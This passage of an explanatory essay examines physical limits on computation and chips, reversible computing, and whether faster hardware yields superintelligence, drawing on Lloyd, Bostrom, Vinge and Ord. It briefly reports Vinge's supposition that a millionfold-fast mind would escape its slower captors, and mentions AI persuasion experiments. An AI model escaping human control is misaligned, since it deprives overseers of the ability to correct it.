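where *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π and *c* is the speed of light. Bekenstein reasoned from black holes. If an object held more information than this, and therefore more entropy, dropping it into a black hole could destroy more entropy than the hole gained. The argument assumes that the second law of thermodynamics still holds when black holes are involved.

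A kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere can hold at most 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. The limit for a 1.4-kilogram brain is about 2.4 × 10⁴² bits. A complete physical description of a brain is therefore finite, as it must be for emulation to be possible in principle, but it could be about 10¹⁹ times larger than all the digital storage in the world.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd worked out what the best possible laptop could do, assuming a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, began with its speed:

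1. The energy in one kilogram is *mc*², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules.
2. By the Margolus-Levitin formula, a machine with energy *E* can perform at most 4*E*/*h* operations a second.
3. The result is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

Lloyd used the rate for switching between two states. Using the rate for long sequences of states would halve his answer. He also showed that dividing the energy among more gates does not change the total rate, because each gate slows down in proportion.

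To find the memory capacity, he calculated the entropy of a litre of radiation with the same energy and got about 2 × 10³¹ bits. This is far below Bekenstein's bound, which only black holes reach. Each bit could flip about 10¹⁹ times a second.

The laptop would have to convert all its matter into energy to reach these figures. Its memory would be a plasma at 590 million kelvin, which Lloyd compared to a thermonuclear explosion. No known method could contain or control it.

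Correcting errors would be just as hard. The machine has to expel each wrong bit as heat through its surface, which can radiate only a limited amount. Lloyd calculated that it would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in 10¹⁰ operations. Even at that rate, it would have to take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun emits.

He also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. It would hold about 10²⁵ bits, and the forces between nuclei and electrons would let each bit change about 10¹⁵ times a second, for a total of 10⁴⁰ operations a second. Getting data in and out would be a serious problem, because reading just 10²³ bits at 10¹² bits a second would take more than 3,000 years.

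Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ operations a second, a factor of 10²⁵ below the figure for the machine made of ordinary matter. Most of that gap is in throughput. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross a machine 10 centimetres wide, and in that time each bit of Lloyd's laptop would flip billions of times. If a thought needs as many signal round trips across the whole machine as Bostrom's size calculation assumed for a brain, the laptop could think at most about 15 million times faster than a person.

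A machine for purely sequential work would have to be smaller. At the extreme, Lloyd imagined compressing the kilogram into a black hole about 10⁻²⁷ metres in radius, where a signal could travel around the hole in about the time a bit takes to flip. It would hold about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits and evaporate within about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. Nobody knows whether a black hole can compute, because answering that requires a theory of quantum gravity that physicists don't yet have.

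### Limits on chips

Engineers will run out of ways to improve today's chips long before they approach Lloyd's figures. One reason is that a transistor starts to switch by accident as its gate (the part that turns the current on and off) gets shorter, because the energy needed to switch it falls towards the energy of random thermal motion. Asterisk cites a 2015 estimate that this happens in silicon at 4 to 5 nanometres. Other materials allow smaller gates, and a team at Tsinghua University has reported one of 0.34 nanometres, but a chip needs billions of transistors that all work.

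Manufacturing sets another limit. Chipmakers print circuits with ultraviolet light, which can't form features much smaller than half its wavelength. X-rays have shorter wavelengths, but they knock electrons loose in the material, which blurs the pattern. Smaller transistors also aren't always cheaper. According to figures Asterisk cites, the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011.

Stacking circuits in layers avoids the need for smaller transistors, but the inner layers are hard to cool. Memory is especially sensitive to heat because stored data fades faster at high temperatures, so the chip has to refresh it more often, which produces more heat. Optical switches can be up to a million times faster than transistors, but the channels that guide the light have to be hundreds of nanometres wide, which means far fewer fit in the same space.

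Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how much more efficient conventional chips could become. Their work is the source of the roughly 200-fold figure that the research group Epoch AI has given for the remaining room. They divided the energy of one arithmetic operation into two parts:

energy = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

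They considered 4-bit numbers, which need the simplest circuits, and gave each quantity a range.

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Switches, and wires charged, per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Wire capacitance | 20 to 200 picofarads per metre |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

At the midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale, the switches and the wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, which would allow about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues then drew random values from the ranges many times. Their central estimate was lower, at 4.7 × 10¹⁵, because a large value for either part dominates the sum.

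To compare this limit with the efficiency of an H100, they assumed that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The limit is then 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² per joule, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. The uncertainty is about a factor of five either way, so an improvement of 40-fold to 1,000-fold is plausible.

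Newer chips have already made some of that improvement. Nvidia's B200 performs about 2.25 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, which leaves room for a further improvement by a factor of about 130. At 4 bits it performs four times as many operations per joule, not 16 times as many, so by that measure the remaining factor is about 500.

The voltage range is among the least certain inputs. In theory a transistor can work at 36 millivolts, but it would then carry only about four times as much current when on as when off, and chips would need a lot of error correction. Ho and colleagues therefore assumed a minimum of 100 millivolts. Their estimate excludes optical links, analogue circuits, chips that do arithmetic inside their memory, and circuits that recover the energy used in switching.

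### Reversible computing

Ordinary logic constantly erases information, so the Landauer limit applies to it. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so three different pairs of inputs give the same output, 0. Once the inputs are gone, nobody can tell from a 0 which pair produced it.

A Toffoli gate can compute the AND of two bits without losing information. It takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends as the AND of the first two. Applying the gate again restores all three bits. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation with reversible steps like this.

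The extra bits accumulate, but Bennett found a way to clear them. The computer finishes the calculation, copies the answer into blank memory and then runs every step backwards. This returns the intermediate bits to their starting values without erasing them, but the whole process takes roughly twice as many steps.

David Wolpert doubts that this saves anything. According to Open Philanthropy's notes on its interview with him, he argues that anyone who reuses the computer must erase the old input and everything the computer stored along the way, which cancels the savings. He also points out that a logically reversible gate can still waste energy when it physically operates.

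Wolpert is right that the old input and answer must be stored or erased. But Bennett's method clears the intermediate bits without erasing them, and these make up nearly all the bits in a long calculation. Suppose a program turns 1,000 bits into another 1,000 by way of a million intermediate bits. Preparing for the next run then means erasing 2,000 bits rather than a million. A mind also takes in new data continually, but erasing it would take little power. Zheng and Meister estimate that two eyes can transmit about 3 billion bits a second, and erasing them all at the Landauer limit would take about 10⁻¹¹ watts.

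Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) show in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* that a reversible circuit can copy any amount of information into blank memory while producing almost no heat. But the memory must be blanked first, and the heat approaches zero only as the copying becomes infinitely slow.

The same trade-off appears in real circuits. Charging a wire suddenly to voltage *V* loses ½*CV*² as heat, where *C* is its capacitance. If the voltage rises gradually over a time *T*, the loss is only about (*RC*/*T*)*CV*², where *R* is the resistance. When *T* is 100 times *RC*, the loss is about 2% of the loss from sudden charging.

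A fast machine mind could run more slowly and remain fast. A 2-gigahertz chip slowed a hundredfold would still complete 20 million cycles a second, 200,000 times the rate of neural steps. Doing the same total work in the same time would take a hundred times as much silicon.

Lloyd noted in 2000 that engineers had built small reversible circuits that give off much less heat than ordinary ones. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing announced a test chip that recovered part of its circuits' energy. The chip is still far from a processor that could run a large AI model. Ho and colleagues write that engineers would have to redesign circuits substantially to keep signals synchronized.

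### Forethought's estimate

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) adds up the room for improvement in chips, chip production and software. It measures progress in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were more hardware. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, published it as a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions.

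At room temperature, the Landauer limit allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. An operation on two 8-bit numbers produces one 8-bit result, so it loses at least 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to cover intermediate steps. This gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Chips achieve about 10¹³, which is lower by a factor of 3 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

The weakest assumption is the 10 erasures. A conventional multiplier switches many more transistors than that, so the estimate requires circuits that are almost entirely reversible inside, even though Forethought presents it as a ceiling without reversible computing. The estimate also makes no allowance for reliability. The most optimistic figure that Ho and colleagues give for transistor switching alone is 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule at 4 bits. If energy grows with the square of the precision, the figure falls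 to about 3 × 10¹⁷ at 8 bits, a hundredth of Forethought's ceiling. That would leave 4.5 orders of magnitude of room for improvement.

**Chip production.** Forethought estimates that AI uses 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and supposes that this share could grow a hundredfold. It multiplies this by 3,000 for solar power on Earth, which gives 300,000, and rounds that down to 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing all of the Sun's output would add about 9 more.

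The factor of 3,000 is the most doubtful. The world economy uses roughly 20 terawatts, and 3,000 times that would be about a third of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The step to the Sun's whole output assumes that people could surround the Sun with collectors. Either expansion would raise throughput but would not make any individual mind faster. Signals would take over 16 minutes to cross a ring of computers as wide as the Earth's orbit.

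Forethought estimates that software could improve by 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12. It puts a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ FLOP, which matches 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for about 32 years, and it projected that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP. Software could therefore improve by 5 orders of magnitude if AI learned as efficiently as a person. Forethought adds 4 to 10 more because a person sees limited data of mixed quality and evolution may not have found the best way to learn.

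These 12 orders of magnitude depend on Carlsmith's disputed estimate for the brain, on the assumption that GPT-6 gets as much from each operation as a brain does, and on a judgement about how much better than a brain a learner could be, so they don't follow from any law of physics.

The total is about 23 orders of magnitude with energy from the Earth and 32 with all of the Sun's energy. Forethought sets aside human constraints such as regulation, and notes that progress could slow long before reaching these limits.

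### The brain on the same scale

If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, it gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP from each joule.

| System | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| Chips in 2025, by Forethought's estimate | 10¹³ |
| Brain, by Carlsmith's central estimate | 5 × 10¹³ |
| Limit of conventional chips, 16-bit | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Limit of conventional chips, 4-bit | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Forethought's Landauer ceiling, 8-bit | 3 × 10¹⁹ |

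On these figures, the brain is more efficient than current chips, but conventional chips could eventually beat it by a factor of 6 to 90. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s instead, the brain gets 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, and even the best conventional chip would only match it. The Landauer ceiling is 600,000 times the brain's central figure, close to Yudkowsky's factor of a million, but it depends on the same doubtful assumption of 10 erasures per operation.

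### From joules to intelligence

These limits all apply to operations, bits or joules, not to what a mind can achieve with a given number of operations. For example, a good chess program can beat a bad one that examines a thousand times as many positions.

In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) try to derive limits on how fast AI can improve from limits on power, cooling and memory bandwidth. They define capability as a weighted average of how far a system has reduced its errors on a fixed set of tests. In their model, capability can become infinite in a finite time only if each gain in capability speeds up improvement more than proportionally. Physical limits can rule this out by capping resources, but that result also depends on an assumed scaling formula linking resources to capability.

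Takahashi and Hayashi propose two more direct measures. Their measure of learning, which they call epiplexity, counts the bits of an environment's structure that an agent's memory has captured. A robot that works out which of 1,024 equally likely mazes it is in has gained 10 bits. Their measure of control, called empowerment, measures in bits how many distinct outcomes an agent can reliably bring about. A robot that can go to any of eight rooms has 3 bits of empowerment. Dividing either number by the energy used gives a measure of efficiency.

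An agent that keeps reusing the same memory must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat for each bit of structure it learns, counting the heat released in preparing any blank memory it receives. At room temperature, this derived limit allows at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule. A limit of about the same size has been suggested for control but not proved.

The learning limit improves on counting operations because it includes only bits that reveal something about the environment. But it treats all structure as equally valuable. Ten bits that identify a maze count the same as ten bits that pick out the correct theory from 1,024 candidates. Takahashi and Hayashi acknowledge that an agent that has learned a lot may still fail to reach its goals, and that the numbers depend on the benchmark.

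They illustrate this with two language models of different sizes, trained on the same text. The larger model needed 0.45 fewer bits to encode each token of a test, or 4.5 × 10⁸ fewer over a billion tokens. Training it took an estimated 4.4 × 10⁹ more joules, so it saved about 0.1 bits per extra joule. A test of two billion tokens would have doubled that figure with the same models.

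## Whether more computation means more intelligence

A faster mind does more thinking in a day, but not always better thinking. Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality), and the comparison of neurons with transistors supports some of them much better than others.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom illustrates speed superintelligence by imagining an emulation that runs 10,000 times faster than a brain, in a passage that Milan (2024) quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*. The emulation reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. If a friend drops a teacup, the emulation watches it sink towards the carpet for several hours, though a fall from a metre takes 0.45 seconds, which would feel like about an hour and a quarter. The hardware comparison directly supports this form of superintelligence,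 provided that a fast medium can do the brain's processing at all.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines it as a system whose overall performance across many very general domains far exceeds that of any current cognitive system. Easy copying and high throughput help such a system more than fast components do. Cannell estimated that a brain-sized network would need about 1,000 GPUs. Those GPUs could run about 1,000 copies of it at human speed, because they can use each weight they fetch for every copy, but they couldn't run one copy 1,000 times faster.

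Amdahl's law limits what a group gains from extra members. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. A person working ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one.

Readers of the guide disagreed about how much a group gains by growing. One said he had measured scientific output using four lists of significant advances and found that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He blamed the way science recognises and spreads results. A graphene researcher replied that the easy discoveries come first. The first graphene experiment, which won a Nobel prize, needed little more than a sheet of the material and a few wires. Within years, a publishable experiment in the field meant stacking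 graphene and boron nitride in a perfectly clean sandwich and then destroying the surface it sat on. Both explanations fit the reported decline. If the graphene researcher is right, a community of machines would also find discoveries getting harder.

Bostrom compares the gap between quality superintelligence and people to the gap between people and other animals. Component speed is little evidence that machines could reach that level, although some other hardware advantages on his list are relevant, such as room for far more components than a skull can hold. Even the speed advantage depends on software. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that computers tend to outpace people only after someone works out how to make them do the right sort of computation.

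Bostrom argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others, and so all have the same "indirect reach". On this view, a fast but ordinary mind might spend thousands of years of its own time designing a better one. But it would have to be capable of that research to begin with.

### A dog, an average person and a mathematician

*Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a dog's mind running at very high speed. We can compare it with an average person's mind and a leading mathematician's, supposing that all three run a million times faster than normal.

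The dog could react to anything that moves. It could also learn tricks quickly, but only from a trainer as fast as itself, because a one-second command from an ordinary trainer would seem to last eleven and a half days. It couldn't prove a theorem, and trial and error wouldn't help. If it hit a million random keys a second on a keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar, it would need about 10¹⁵ years, roughly 100,000 times the age of the universe, to produce a particular sequence of 20 characters.

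A dog's cortex has about half a billion neurons, a thirtieth of the human number. If dog and human neurons fire at similar rates, a dog's cortex running 30 times faster would produce as many spikes per second as a human one, but we would not expect the dog to be able to talk. Two brains can therefore have the same throughput and very different abilities.

An average person thinking a million times faster could learn dozens of languages, read a law library, and become competent in any subject that books and practice can teach. Vinge called such a mind weakly superhuman. He thought it would find a way to escape captors who were a million times slower, but he expected it to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Two weeks outside would be 38,000 years for that person, and Vinge thought a mind whose capacity never grew would come to resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand.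 It is hard to say whether an ordinary person with unlimited patience would ever discover general relativity.

The mathematician would gain the most, because proofs need no laboratory and a mathematician can check each step. Andrew Wiles worked for about seven years on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which would take under four minutes at this speed. But Wiles relied on other people's results, and a lone fast mathematician would have to find any missing results without help. Some problems might stay unsolved because the mathematician never has the necessary idea.

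An average person's neurons fire at much the same rates as a mathematician's, so minds can differ greatly in ability even when their hardware runs at the same speed. This comparison doesn't show how far ability could rise above that of the best human minds.

### What speed cannot buy

Some experiments depend on processes that faster thinking can't speed up. A fast-growing bacterium divides about every 20 minutes, which would be 38 years to a mind running a million times faster than a human's. Suppose a project needs a year of thought and a year of waiting for results. Thinking a million times faster cuts the year of thought almost to nothing, but the year of waiting remains, so the project finishes only about twice as fast. A better thinker could still save time by choosing experiments that reveal more, or by running many at once.

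**Chaotic systems.** If the errors in a forecast of a chaotic system double every *d* days, the forecast stays useful for about

*d* × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ starting error)

days. With a doubling time of two days, measurements a million times more precise would extend the forecast by only 40 days, because a million is about 20 doublings. For weather the gain would be much smaller, since errors in small features such as individual clouds double within hours. Meteorologists put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at around two weeks. A faster processor can run a finer model, but it doesn't make the measurements any more precise.

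**Exponential growth.** One way to find out whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total is to check every combination. Each number is either in or out, so *n* numbers have 2ⁿ combinations, and each extra number doubles the work. A machine that checks a billion combinations a second can handle 46 numbers in a day. A machine a million times faster can handle 66, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, at 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second and one operation per combination, could handle only 184 numbers in a day.

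| How the cost grows with size *n* | Gain from a million-fold speed-up |
|---|---|
| In proportion to *n* | Problems a million times larger |
| *n*² | Problems 1,000 times larger |
| *n*³ | Problems 100 times larger |
| 2ⁿ | 20 more elements |

A better method can achieve more than this speed-up. One such method splits the list in half, works out every possible sum within each half, and looks for a sum from each half that together give the total. The work then doubles only with every two extra numbers, so the original machine could handle nearly 90 numbers in a day if it had enough memory. Many practical problems also don't need a perfect answer. Chess programs beat every human player, even though no computer can work out perfect play.

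More computation cannot supply missing data. Nobody can read Linear A, a script used in Crete over 3,000 years ago. Only a few thousand signs survive, mostly in short inscriptions, and the language is unknown. A faster mind could test more theories about the script, but several might fit the surviving text equally well, and more thought would not provide the extra inscriptions needed to choose between them.

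### How much better a larger system gets

More computation can also go toward making a system larger or training it longer, rather than making it faster. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's average error in predicting text was inversely proportional to the 0.05 power of the computation used to train it, so a million times more computation only about halved the error. The improvement was regular across many orders of magnitude, which is good evidence that more computation helps, although halving the prediction error isn't the same as doubling intelligence.

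Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains why such comparisons are ambiguous. In chess, each 400-point gain in Elo rating multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. If a program gains 400 points a decade, its progress is linear in rating but exponential in odds. Neither scale is obviously the true measure of playing strength, and general intelligence has no agreed scale.

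Ord also doubts that unlimited computation would be enough for general ability. Much recent progress comes from training models on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding. Performance may level off on tasks where no such check exists.

### How much room there is above human ability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think speed rarely matters. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that machines far outperform people at chess, but say that few real tasks need long, fast calculations or quick reactions. For tasks that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools and people supervise the whole system.

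Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in many other tasks, much of the error comes from chance and people are already close to the limit. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster says 70% and scores 0.21 on average. A person who says 60% scores 0.22, which is only slightly worse. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

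*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that humans understand too little to tell how much of the world is chance. If a better-informed forecaster could tell that the same event was 95% likely, the expected score would fall below 0.05, and the 70% would have reflected human ignorance.

The reply gives the example of predicting protein structure, where it says human accuracy levelled off at about 40% before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. The earlier predictions also came largely from computer programs, so the gain came from a better method and not from speed alone. AlphaFold had also learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had determined over decades. The reply's other example is mathematics, where an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Both cases show that it was possible to improve on what experts had achieved, in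 fields where results can be checked.

In forecasting, the evidence is less clear. According to Forecasting Research Institute figures cited in the reply, language models had passed the median member of the public but were still about 20% behind superforecasters, people with outstanding records of accuracy. The institute projected that models would catch up by mid-2027. These figures don't support the reply's claim that Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is already being falsified. Even a tie would be consistent with the prediction, but a clear lead over teams of trained forecasters would contradict it.

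The reply cites a 2025 experiment on persuasion in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, was more persuasive than people in most one-on-one debates. People lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, so the experiment doesn't test whether AI is better at getting people to act against their own interests. The reply also mentions deaths linked to chatbots, but these cases don't show whether a chatbot has more influence than a skilled person.

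Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people owe their power to knowledge and technology, since modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can change the planet's climate. They say AI should therefore be compared with people who use AI, and that there is no useful sense in which AI is the more intelligent of the two. The reply objects that this comparison credits people with every improvement in AI. It cites chess, where Garry Kasparov long promoted teams of a person and a computer, but by about 2013 the person no longer added anything.

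Neither argument shows that greater intelligence is impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, but they question how much difference those capabilities would make. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that many limits on an AI's power are external, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

### Ord's ceilings

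Ord asks how far and how fast AI could improve if each system helped build the next. He lists six ceilings at which improvement might stop.

| Ceiling | Why it might stop improvement |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner has to do experiments, can lose an unfair game, and may be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents |
| Intelligence per unit of resource | The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expanding beyond it would be slow |
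| The hardware paradigm | The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows |
| The algorithmic paradigm | The best possible neural network may be far below what the same computation could achieve |
| Training data | Existing data covers some skills poorly, especially those that are hard to put into words |
| Earlier limits | The first system may have flaws that stall the process before it reaches any other ceiling |

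Transistor speeds and the laws of physics mainly concern hardware and resources, so a machine could have hardware at the physical limit and still be held back by its algorithms or data. Ord warns that people discussing self-improving AI often assume it would stop improving only at the limits of intelligence itself, and so picture the result as perfectly rational or all-knowing.

In a 1985 model, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff supposed that AIs working as researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster machines, they take one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, by which point speed would be infinite.

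Ord objects that the time for one round of improvement, which he calls the generation time, can't shrink to nothing. Suppose each round also includes a month of building and testing that faster thinking can't shorten. Ten rounds then take 58 months, and each later round takes a little over a month. Speed still doubles about every month, but it never becomes infinite. Ord expects some rounds, such as rewriting the software around a model, to take seconds, and others, such as replacing the machines that print chips, to take decades. Growth may therefore speed up, settle into a fast exponential, and then level off at one of the ceilings.

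### From brain efficiency to the pace of progress

Cannell claims that the brain is close to the practical limits of energy efficiency. He infers that chips will have used up most of their possible improvement by the time they match it, so progress beyond human level should be slower than if the brain were far less efficient. If the brain were a million times less efficient than those limits, chips that matched it could still improve a million-fold. He estimates that this would take perhaps two decades at current rates, assuming one doubling a year, and thinks self-improving AI might do it much faster. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he argues against the idea that an AI could go from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilisation within days or hours.

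Critics replied that better algorithms could drive the rise even if chips stopped improving. *Brain Efficiency* distinguishes software efficiency from efficiency in energy, space, speed, circuits and data, and says it doesn't directly address software. Forethought's rough estimate for software alone is 12 orders of magnitude.

One commenter asked whether the same argument would show that animal brains are near the limits too. If a dog's brain uses energy about as well as a human brain, energy efficiency can't explain the difference in intelligence, and it is weak evidence about intelligence above the human level.

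Another objection is that fast chips could run algorithms that are too slow to be useful in a brain. A method for recognising images might need far fewer operations in total than the brain's method, but 1,000 steps in a row. At 10 milliseconds a step, a brain would take 10 seconds over each image, so the method would have given animals little evolutionary advantage. A chip could run it in well under a millisecond. Nobody has shown that such a method exists for thinking in general, but if one did, fast components would allow better thinking as well as faster thinking.

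Cannell agrees that algorithms hold AI back today. He said that if people knew the brain's remaining secrets, they could already train about 1,000 human-like agents on a similar number of GPUs. His inference is therefore reasonable as a claim about hardware efficiency, but it doesn't imply a limit on the overall pace of AI progress.

### Why the argument gives no date

Clock rates have barely changed since 2004, so chips have been about ten million times faster than neurons for more than twenty years. AI improved enormously over that period because of larger computers, more data and better methods. The speed ratio therefore can't be used to predict when the next advance will come.

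Forecasts that do give dates rely on other evidence. In 1993 Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this on the steady growth of computing power, not on the speed of neurons. He described a 1992 workshop where a minority thought that the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's power, while others thought they might be short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every year, closing the smaller gap would take about 10 years and the larger one about 33. Someone would still have to write or train the software, and the laws of physics don't determine how long that takes.
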